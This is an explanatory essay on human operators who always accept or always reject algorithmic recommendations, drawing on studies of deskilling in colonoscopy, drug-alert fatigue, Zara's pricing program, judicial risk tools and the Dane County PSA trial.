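
A caseworker who knows these figures and nothing else about the disagreement should defer to the system. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference may be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people, particularly on tasks that people can't verify.

But an operator often does know something else. In another of their examples, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. The software rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the software learned from data with too few people in this kind of work, but follows it because it is usually right. The 84% is an average over all disagreements, so it is a poor guide to a case where the operator can see why the software might be wrong.

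Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study in which 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own answer with a conflicting one from the AI. This improved the result 29 times and turned a correct assessment into a wrong one 38 times. These numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that the pathologists knew when to defer to the AI.

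Jovchevski and colleagues add a moral argument that when a decision has grave consequences, the person in the loop has a duty to justify it with reasons about the case. "There was contrary evidence, but the system is usually right" is a reason about the system. A person who can offer only that has not done the job the organisation put them there to do. The father on the telephone could make the same objection to Marijke, who hadn't even found the contrary evidence.

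### Loss of skill

If the software breaks down, the city will expect Marijke to assess claims herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the operator of an automated plant has to take over in difficult situations, but gets no practice because the machine handles the easy ones.

Loss of practice is one part of what researchers now call the control problem. People also struggle to follow a system that works faster than they can think. They can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Once they trust the system, they stop trying to monitor it. Mostly reliable systems are the most dangerous in this respect, because people stay alert when they use a poor system and seldom have to correct a nearly perfect one.

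The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software, which marked possible growths on the doctor's screen, switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors still did many examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

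*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. The doctors performed a total of 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

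| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not part of the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, as the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It is less certain that AI caused the drop. The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after adjusting for both. However, the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal variation or other changes over time could also explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

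If AI was the cause, a change in the doctors' attention is a more plausible explanation than their forgetting how to recognise an adenoma. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose that skill. Scientific American quotes the researchers' suggestion that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Reduced attention would be bad for patients, but perhaps easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

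The Norwegian study doesn't refute the Polish one. Its experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The confidence interval for their results also extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors gained practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

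Training with AI might even make people better at working without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies on their own than those who trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

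Loss of skill could also make AI look more helpful than it is. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If some of those doctors alternated between working with and without AI, and exposure to AI made their unassisted work worse, part of the apparent gain came from a decline in the comparison group.

Unlike Marijke, these doctors all steered the camera and watched the screen in every examination, whatever the software marked. She has stopped reading files, so she gets less practice than they did, and a new colleague who copies her may never learn to assess a claim. Her loss of skill could well be larger than theirs, but these studies can't show by how much.

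### What the family is owed

Two arguments suggest that the family has been wronged even if the decision is right and they don't care whether Marijke keeps her skills.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where people think that a human is involved in a decision but no human has any real influence on it. The term comes from design, where a skeuomorph is a feature that has outlived its function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. A person who deals with such a system may waste time on an emotional appeal to someone who can't change anything. The public also loses the chance to debate whether it wants machines to make these decisions, because people don't know that machines already do.

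A person's presence can be worth having even when it doesn't change the outcome. Many people think, for example, that a patient should hear a fatal diagnosis from a person in the room. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also tell the possibly apocryphal story of an American cake mix that sold badly until the manufacturer took out the powdered egg, so that people could add a fresh one and feel they had baked something. That feeling is harmless, but the father who believes that a caseworker considered his claim may decide not to appeal.

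Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that some decisions would be unjust if a machine made them, even if human experts agreed that they were right. These are decisions in which someone's fundamental interests are at stake, especially life and liberty. She argues that respect for that person's dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. She bases this mainly on people's shared vulnerability and on a responsibility for one another that they shouldn't hand to a machine, and less on the need for somebody to be accountable for mistakes.

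Marijke's signature would not satisfy Susienka, because Marijke doesn't own the refusal in this sense. But Susienka's argument has to be weighed against accuracy. Suppose a judge wrongly imprisons ten defendants in every hundred and a program would wrongly imprison five. Insisting on the judge means wrongly imprisoning five more people, who might reasonably prefer a correct decision from a machine. It may also be unclear which decisions are serious enough for her argument to apply. A benefit claim is not a matter of life or liberty in the usual sense, though it can feel close to one for a family that can't pay for food. Susienka herself concludes only that, before AI spreads further in such areas, there should be a franker public discussion of what might be lost.

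### Lavender

The dignity argument is most familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons. Its supporters say that a machine can't appreciate the value of a human life, so leaving it to decide whom to kill disrespects the people it kills. Many conclude that a person must approve each attack, but that only helps if the person considers the attack before approving it.

In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender in the Gaza war to list people as potential targets. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the evidence, analysts often approved these targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes in only a few seconds. The military denied using an AI system to identify people as terrorist operatives. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently.

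The two accounts conflict on what the system did, but less on what the analysts did, because the military described what its rules require, while Abraham's sources described what happened in practice. A rule requiring an independent examination gives an analyst formal authority, but it is not evidence that an analyst who approved a target in a few seconds examined it independently.

If the reporting is right, the case meets every part of the cog complaint, and people were killed as a result. Jovchevski and colleagues class such killings as wrongful use or malicious misuse of a decision-support system, while some other researchers call the case automation bias. They argue that bias requires a realistic opportunity to check, so analysts without one were not biased. This puts more of the responsibility on the commanders who set the pace, but it need not clear the analysts, who could have known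 that a few seconds was not enough to decide whether someone should be killed.

Jovchevski and colleagues also claim that a fatal error is morally more troubling when a person in the loop defers to the system than when a fully autonomous system makes the same error. The result is the same for the victim, but the person who defers has failed in a duty that an autonomous weapon doesn't have. The person's approval can also mislead the public about how the military chooses its targets, the danger that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe.

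### In defence of the cog

Long before they had computers, officials applied rules that they had not written. A caseworker with a rule book fifty years ago also had to refuse a claimant whose income was slightly over the limit. Most people would want that, because an official who ignored the law out of sympathy could also ignore it out of dislike. Avola, the program in the Dutch city, applies the same kind of written rules.

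However, someone still has to work out how the rules apply to the case. The caseworker with the pencil had to decide whether a deposit from a claimant's brother was income or a loan, and whether two people at one address were a household. These questions need judgement even if the rule itself leaves no room for it. When Marijke confirms a recommendation, she also confirms the answers to these questions, which came from the software or from whatever somebody typed into a form.

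Always accepting the advice also makes decisions uniform. Two families with the same income and rent get the same answer, regardless of who is on duty or how the family comes across on the telephone, which Henk can't guarantee. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that people may prefer full automation for routine, uncontroversial decisions and for some very serious ones, such as those settled by lottery because people don't want anyone to judge who is more deserving.

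Mistakes are uniform too. If the software misreads one kind of payslip, it will wrongly refuse every family that has one. A single correction can then fix all those cases, which is much easier than finding the separate mistakes of twenty caseworkers, but someone other than Marijke will have to notice the pattern first.

The best defence of employing an operator who nearly always accepts a system's output is that they might reject it when accepting it would be a disaster, even if that happens only once in their career. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.

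This defence covers people who almost never intervene, but not Marijke, who never does. Their records look identical until the disaster happens. The control problem is also worst in such a job, because years of correct output prepare an operator poorly for noticing the first serious mistake. An organisation that relies on this defence should test its operators with occasional false recommendations, as long as nobody outside the test can be harmed.

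### Nine roles

Someone who always follows the advice may still be useful in other ways. The table lists Crootof and colleagues' nine roles and shows what is left of each for Marijke.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What is left if Marijke accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and adapt decisions to the case | Nothing |
| Resilience | Take over if the system fails | Something, if the failure is obvious and she can still assess a claim |
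| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | She can repeat the software's reasons |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | She can be courteous, but she has not considered their case |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | There is a name, though perhaps the wrong one |
| Stand-in | Represent human involvement and human values | The appearance |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A few seconds per claim, and nothing goes out at night |
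| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Everything |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Everything |

The corrective role disappears, while the others remain to different degrees. Marijke will notice if the screen goes blank and can get out the rule book, but she will approve any wrong recommendations that look normal.

An operator who always follows the algorithm's advice still slows it down. MIDAS could accuse people of fraud around the clock without human involvement. Marijke can approve only so many letters in a day, so a faulty update would do less damage before somebody outside the office complained. A limit on letters per hour would have the same effect and cost less than her salary.

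The interface role may even improve. Since Marijke no longer reads files, she has time to help people fill in forms, find missing documents and understand their letters. A document she helps someone find can change the facts given to the software, and so its recommendation, although she doesn't change what it recommends on a given set of facts. A count of overrides would miss this influence because it comes before the recommendation.

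She could also hear appeals, though a colleague would be better, since few people like finding their own mistakes. The office would then accept every recommendation at first, and a person would read the file only if the claimant objected. This is a sensible use of scarce time if the people with good grounds for an appeal make one. In the invented office where 5% of claims fail the conditions, the software wrongly refuses 95 families of 1,000 claimants. If one in ten of them appeals, nine or ten families get a human decision and about 85 do not.

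## How operators come to reject every recommendation

Henk, the caseworker who ignores every recommendation, is sometimes right to do so. Suppose the city installs a second program, which looks for fraud. Of every 1,000 claims, 5 are fraudulent, and the program flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. That makes 4 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so only about 4% of flags are correct. A well-forged payslip looks like a genuine one, so Henk can't tell from the file which flags are correct and has to treat them all alike.

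If Henk stops payment on every flagged claim, he catches 4 frauds and cuts off about 100 honest families. If he ignores the flags, he cuts off nobody but misses the 4 frauds. He should therefore ignore every flag unless missing a fraud is more than about 25 times as bad as cutting off an honest family, which few people would believe. The answer changes for the same program in an office where 200 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent.

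| | 5 frauds in 1,000 claims | 200 frauds in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 4 | 160 |
| Frauds not flagged | 1 | 40 |
| Honest claims flagged | about 100 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4% | 67% |
| Acting on every flag pays if a missed fraud is worse than | 25 false alarms | half a false alarm |

If the city transfers Henk to the second office and he keeps ignoring the flags, he lets through 160 frauds he could have stopped. Researchers call this disuse, the neglect or rejection of automated advice that would have helped. Henk rejects every flag in both offices, so nobody could tell from his override rate whether his habit was sensible.

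The calculation also depends on what acting on a flag involves. Suppose Henk can ring the employer named on the payslip instead of stopping the payment, and each call takes 20 minutes. In the first office, 104 calls would take about 35 hours, or nearly nine hours for each fraud he finds. If a typical fraud costs the city thousands of euros, the calls are worth the time. Rejecting every flag in the first office is reasonable only if Henk has no quick way to check them.

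Disuse can make decisions much less accurate. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020), people saw a program's verdict on whether a statement was truthful and could adjust it freely. The program alone was right about 69% of the time, but people's adjustments reduced accuracy to the level of chance. They tended to move the verdict towards "truthful" whether the statement was true or not, so they recognised more honest statements than the program did (76% against 60%) but caught only 25% of the lies, compared with the program's 76%. Dislike of the program need not be the cause, since a general readiness to believe people would have the same effect.

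### Drug alerts that doctors click away

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when two of a patient's drugs may interact badly, and doctors override most of these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study that found override rates from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

Many of the warnings deserve to be overridden. The same article describes a large academic hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant, so a doctor who overrode every alert would have been right about 44 times per admission and wrong about 4 times.

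But dismissing 44 alerts affects how a doctor treats the next one. A new doctor probably reads each warning, finds that most concern a risk that is tiny or already under control, and starts to read faster. After a few months, the doctor closes the window before taking in which drugs it names. This is usually called alert fatigue, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes it as a form of automatism, in which clinicians override alerts out of habit and overlook ones that could have prevented harm.

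A doctor with alert fatigue may dismiss a good new warning because it looks like the old ones. Unlike Henk in the first fraud office, who could defend his policy with a calculation, the doctor has not decided how to treat alerts. Research cited in *Using shared clinical decision support* found that the more alerts appeared during a patient's visit, the less attention clinicians paid to each.

Users of coding agents can get a similar fatigue, but they end up approving everything. In both cases, tired people click whatever lets them get on with their work, which is "approve" for a programmer and "override" for a doctor halfway through a prescription.

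A high override rate does not prove that patients are in danger, though. *Using shared clinical decision support* concludes that such rates effectively negate the safety benefits of alerts, but this follows only if doctors override important warnings about as often as trivial ones. If 92% of alerts are trivial, a doctor could override 92% of all alerts without missing an important one.

Doctors who override an alert may also accept part of its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts during 2020 at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 6,551 of them, or 92%. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of overrides, doctors kept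 the drug but said they would follow the rest of the advice. The recorded reasons don't show whether they did, and a doctor in a hurry may choose whichever reason closes the window.

Doctors pay more attention to some other alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about ibuprofen and related painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some of these drugs. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), with rates of 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. Of those overrides, 845 were for patients with a record of taking such painkillers before. For all other patients, doctors overrode only 37 of 949 alerts (about 4%). Those who overrode alerts for previous users presumably reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug without trouble could take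 it again. If so, they were considering the patient's history rather than dismissing alerts out of fatigue, although past use doesn't guarantee safety.

### One visible mistake

False alarms wear operators down gradually, but a single mistake can also put someone off an algorithm. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *When People Don't Trust Algorithms*, the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst says his interest in the subject came from old papers by Robyn Dawes. Dawes predicted how students would perform by averaging four or five equally weighted variables, such as grades and test scores. This crude formula did significantly better than admissions experts. Other researchers then found that algorithms beat people in most of the areas they tested, yet people still preferred their own judgement.

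*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Later research suggests that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's.

Suppose the benefits software is right about 98% of claims and a caseworker is right about 90%. In 50 claims, the software will make about one mistake and the caseworker about five. A caseworker who gives up on the software after its first mistake is comparing it with perfection rather than with the alternative, which is their own judgment. This error is easy to make because caseworkers notice the software's mistakes on claims they would have got right themselves. When the software is right and the caseworker is wrong, the caseworker sees only a disagreement and may count it as another mistake by the software.

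Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), where people relied more on advice from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings are compatible. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen point out in *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) that people seem quite willing to rely on an algorithm when they have not seen it make mistakes. A new caseworker could therefore start like Marijke and become like Henk after one bad refusal.

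Researchers still disagree about whether people also distrust algorithms from the start. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems in which people and machines share decisions, holds that aversion occurs however well the machine performs and is stronger when the machine fails. Schaap and colleagues found little sign of a default aversion in three experiments, in which 841 people in total chose between algorithms and human decision-makers in financial and romantic matters. Participants weighed how good the result would be against how much say they would keep, and the balance depended on the context. Schaap and colleagues also criticise some earlier experiments for telling people less about the algorithm's expertise than about the human's, which made the human look like the safer choice.

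The case that people become averse to algorithms in reaction to mistakes is therefore stronger than the case that they start out averse. But neither kind of experiment describes Henk's situation very well, because choosing who should make a decision for you differs from overruling a machine at work.

People can also reject advice because it looks wrong. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri analysed a computer game in which players run a kitchen and have to get four burgers chopped, cooked and plated after their best cook has left. An algorithm that had analysed earlier games produced the tip that the server should cook two of the burgers. This seemed absurd to many players, because the server took 12 units of time to cook a burger and the sous-chef took 8. It was still the best plan, presumably because it left the sous-chef free to chop and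 plate.

In the original experiment, by Bastani and colleagues, 19% of players who received this tip reached the best possible result in the final round, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. Yet only 24% to 48% followed it, while 83% to 88% followed a tip from earlier players that the server should cook once. (Some of those players would probably have let the server cook once anyway, so the second range overstates that tip's influence.)

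One player tried the algorithm's tip in the first round after the cook left and needed 41 units of time. That player then dropped the tip and took 38 in each remaining round. Another ignored it for two rounds, tried it after running into trouble, and finished both remaining rounds in 34, the shortest time possible. The players mostly complained about the tip itself, which they found odd, hard to apply or disappointing on the first attempt, so many might have rejected it just as quickly if it had come from a human chef.

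### Old habits at Zara

Managers at the fashion chain Zara had a different reason to find good advice odd. It conflicted with a rule they had used for years. Every week during a clearance sale, the manager for each country decides which prices to cut. Managers used to work out how long the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sale, and cut the price if the stock would outlast the clearance period. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

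In 2008 Zara tested a program that recommends the prices expected to bring in the most revenue. Clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8%. But *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that during the winter sales of 2010, managers followed only 61.0% of the program's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4% in franchise countries.

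The old rule and the program can disagree even if both work perfectly. For example, a hypothetical shop with 100 jumpers would take €1,600 by selling 80 at €20, or €1,500 by selling all 100 at €15. The program recommends €20, but a manager who judges a sale by what is left on the shelves will worry about the 20 unsold jumpers.

The records fit this explanation. Managers often overrode the program by cutting a price that it recommended leaving alone. The median markdown was zero in the program's recommendations and about 20% in the managers' decisions. Managers also overrode more often when the stock was going to last longer, as they would if they were still using the old rule. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca rule out conflicting incentives, because the managers' pay rose with revenue, which the program maximised. If the pilot is a good guide, overriding the program reduced the managers' own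 pay.

A heavier workload had opposite effects on the two groups of managers. With each additional price category in a product group, managers in Zara's own-store countries became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. So the pressure that leads Marijke to accept every recommendation can lead someone else to fall back on an old rule.

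Zara later added the revenue measure to managers' screens, but this alone had no clear effect. In 2012 it also added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in countries where Zara owned the stores. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the program least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of that difference may be chance, since extreme scores tend to move closer to the average when measured again.

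Even the franchise managers accepted nearly half the recommendations, far more than Henk did. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* mentions a consumer electronics company whose managers came closer to him, overriding more than 80%.

### Judges who ignored a sentencing tool

Zara's managers knew where to find their recommendations, but some judges in Pennsylvania did not. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges there about a risk assessment tool that the state had introduced in July 2020. Several asked her to show them where it appeared on the form. One didn't believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

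The tool adds up points for characteristics such as age, gender and previous convictions to give a risk score from 0 to 18. The judge doesn't see the score. The form shows "Additional Information" for a defendant at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to seek more background on the defendant before sentencing, typically in a pre-sentence report. The state hoped this would help judges identify people who could receive an alternative sentence.

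Only two of the 15 judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. The state's sentencing commission also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about such tools, so the rest may have used this one even less.

Some judges disliked the idea of a formula. One said in the first ten seconds of the interview that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". About half of the judges worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity. Nine said that judges don't like anyone telling them what to do, though none thought this applied to them. Other researchers have seen police officers and court staff defend their discretion more actively, by stalling or spoiling the data that a system uses, when they feared that it would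 monitor them or limit their choices.

Pruss doesn't think distrust or a threat to judges' discretion was the main cause in Pennsylvania. Most of the judges accepted sentencing guidelines, which also limit their choices, and a slight majority supported using risk assessment somewhere in the criminal process. One judge, a self-described "cheerleader" for such tools, preferred the more detailed one already used in that judge's county.

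She attributes this to how little the tool offered. Judges already had settled habits about when to order a report. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contain little that a judge can't learn by talking to the defendant. A report can take 60 days or longer, and some defendants would spend that time in jail. The commission had also weakened the tool during development. After more than a hundred mostly hostile submissions from the public, it removed the most controversial parts, including the risk information that judges would have seen. The final version showed judges the same two words for the safest defendants and the most dangerous ones.

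The judges may have told interviewers that the tool wasn't useful because that sounds better than saying it threatened their authority. But some of them were ashamed of how little they knew about the tool, and they had no obvious motive to invent that. If Pruss is right, most of what happened in Pennsylvania was not disuse, because following the recommendations would not have helped much.

### Kentucky's bail reform

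Kentucky made a risk assessment mandatory in bail cases in 2011, and judges responded to it at first. According to The Intercept (2020), a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

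The judges had taken the advice seriously at times. Albright studied a period in Kentucky, between 2011 and 2013, when the recommendations changed but the risk predictions that judges received did not. The new recommendations themselves affected bail decisions. In earlier research that Pruss cites, Albright also found that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which increased racial disparities in release. A judge who had rejected every recommendation could not have increased disparities in this way.

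One explanation for the return to old habits is that judges are protecting their own interests. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* blames the political pressures of getting and keeping a judge's job for Kentucky judges ignoring the recommendations. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the case may be in the newspapers before the next election, but hardly anyone will find out if a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble.

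Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 low-risk defendants, 10 of whom would commit another offence. Releasing them all leads to 10 new offences, and detaining them all needlessly jails 90 people. A judge who minds one new offence more than nine needless detentions would rationally detain everyone. The calculation works like the one for Henk's fraud flags, except that the judge may be counting the damage to their own career. The defendants, who may lose their jobs or homes while they wait in jail, would weigh the two mistakes differently.

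This pressure is probably only part of the explanation. Judges faced the same kind of pressure in the first months, when releases went up, so it can't explain the timing by itself. The attention that came with the new law may have encouraged judges to follow the tool for a while, but a gradual decline over several years could have other causes too.

### Why the operator may never find out

An operator who keeps rejecting good advice may never notice that it is good. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows why, using a mathematical model in which an operator supervises a machine through a long series of decisions. The operator updates their opinion of the machine whenever they see whether it was right, but they see this only when they decide to act.

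ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy. If the doctor takes one, the laboratory result shows whether the machine's recommendation was right, even if the machine advised against it. If the doctor doesn't take one, nobody examines the tissue. A doctor who overrules a recommendation to take a biopsy therefore doesn't find out whether the machine was right.

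So what the operator learns depends on the kind of override. A judge who rejects a recommendation to release someone never sees whether that person would have come back to court, because the person is in jail. Henk has the same problem when he ignores a fraud flag, because nobody investigates the claim and a successful fraud looks the same as an honest claim in the city's records.

De Véricourt and Gurkan find that in some situations the operator never settles whether the machine is better, and keeps overruling it regularly without ever ignoring it completely. In others, the operator may wrongly conclude that the machine is the better judge. Biased learning alone therefore doesn't turn the operator in their model into Henk. It can keep somebody from discovering that the machine is good, and a further habit, such as giving up after a few bad results, could then lead that person to reject every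 recommendation.

Suppose that caseworkers in the second fraud office, where two flags in three are right, check their first three flags and give up if all three are false. The probability of this is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{27}.$$

About one caseworker in 27 would abandon a useful program through bad luck. The others would keep checking and gradually learn how good it was, but the unlucky one would get no more evidence. The kitchen player who dropped the tip after one bad round was in much the same position, except that the researchers could see other players' fast results.

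Henk could find out which kind of office he works in by calling the employers about ten flagged claims, which would take a little over three hours. The chance that all ten flags would be false is about two in three in the first office and 1 in 59,049 in the second.

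## What an algorithm still does when it is always overruled

As long as Henk ignores the fraud program, its flags have no effect on which claims he pays. Whether the city loses anything by this depends on the value of information, a quantity from decision theory. It is the result a person can expect from choosing after seeing an output, minus the result they can expect from the best choice without it. For an action $a$, the true facts of the claim $s$, an output $y$ and a result $u$,

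$$\text{Value} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)].$$

If one action is best whatever the output, both terms equal the expected result of that action, and the value is zero. Advice that never changes the action therefore has no value for that decision, however accurate it is. At ten seconds per claim, a caseworker would still spend nearly three hours reading the advice on 1,000 claims.

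The formula gives the value of the output to someone who makes the best possible use of it. An actual operator can get much less. We can see the difference in Henk's two fraud offices by counting a missed fraud and a wrongly stopped payment as one unit of harm each.

| | 5 frauds in 1,000 claims | 200 frauds in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from paying every claim | 5 | 200 |
| Harm from stopping every flagged claim | about 100 | 120 |
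| Value available from the flags | 0 | 80 |
| Value Henk realises | 0 | 0 |

In the first office, the flags are worthless to anyone who has no quick way to check them. In the second, they could prevent 80 units of harm, but Henk gets nothing from them. A manager who looked only at Henk's results would rate the two programs the same, and might withdraw the second even though a better user could have benefited from it.

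Reading a recommendation and then rejecting it can lead to worse decisions than never reading it. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) gives an example in which a person is right 60% of the time alone but only 40% of the time after studying a recommendation and rejecting it, because studying it leaves less time for the problem itself. The numbers are invented, but the effect is plausible. On these figures, Henk would do better than a colleague who considered every recommendation before rejecting it.

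### Influence that an override can hide

The calculation for the two offices covers only one decision, whether to pay a claim. An operator who rejects every recommendation may still use something else the software provides, in which case they have not ignored the software.

Operators who always overrule an algorithm may still use the facts it presents. Many American judges who decide on bail see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the scoring system from the Dane County trial. Its printout contains risk scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them. A judge can disagree with the recommendation and still learn from the printout that the defendant has missed court before. Lehner and colleagues accept that some programs help in this way, but point out that a program could present the facts without recommending anything. They also observe that a partial analysis is a kind of advice.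 If Henk uses the software's total for a household's income, he trusts it to add correctly, even if he rejects its conclusion about the claim.

A recommendation can also pull a number towards it. Suppose a judge would have set bail at $500, sees a recommendation of $2,000 and settles on $1,000. The court's records contain an override, yet the recommendation has doubled the bail. The loan manager in Xu and Dean's model can feel a pull of any strength. In a slightly more general version of the earlier formula, the manager sees a chance of repayment $n$ and acts as if it were

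$$g(n) = \frac{n^{\gamma}}{n^{\gamma} + (1-n)^{\gamma}}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0, the manager acts on a chance of one half whatever the screen shows. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, a manager who sees 0.94 acts on 0.57, and one who sees 0.06 acts on 0.43. Both figures are far from the number on the screen, so this manager could honestly claim to ignore the screen. But the 14-point gap could easily decide whether an applicant near the cut-off gets a loan.

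Software that sorts the work has an effect before anyone makes a decision. Suppose the program in the second office puts the flagged claims at the top of Henk's list, and he has time to ring the employer about 240 claims out of 1,000. If he works down the list, he will ring about the 240 flagged claims and find 160 frauds. In a random order, he would find about 48. The order of the list determines which claims he checks, even if he disagrees with every flag or never notices one.

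The operator may also have to give a reason for each override. Looking for one could make a caseworker reread the file and think again, in which case the algorithm has influenced the decision. But a caseworker who always overrides the algorithm will soon have a standard sentence to paste in, much as a hurried doctor may pick any reason that closes a drug alert. The city could get caseworkers to reconsider without an algorithm by asking for reasons in a random sample of claims.

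### Two trials of a risk score

The Dane County trial tested whether showing judges the PSA changes their decisions. As Imai and Jiang describe, court staff gave the judge the PSA printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which came next, so a prosecutor could not steer a case into one group. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers then followed the defendants for two years.

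*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which, unlike the preliminary data, show a modest but clear shift towards the recommendations. The shift is easiest to see among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime.

| Decision | Judge saw the score | Judge did not see it |
|---|---|---|
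| Release on a signature | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

This shift had no detectable effect on other outcomes. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases when the judge had the score and 27% when the judge didn't. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities hardly differed either. The score influenced decisions without producing any of the improvements the county had hoped for, which is a different failure from Henk's.

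Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The score may have been poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones in this county, and bail itself may rarely have changed how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after release on a signature but not after, say, low cash bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions could not have prevented much crime, though they might have spared some people an unnecessary stay in jail. Before this was settled, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

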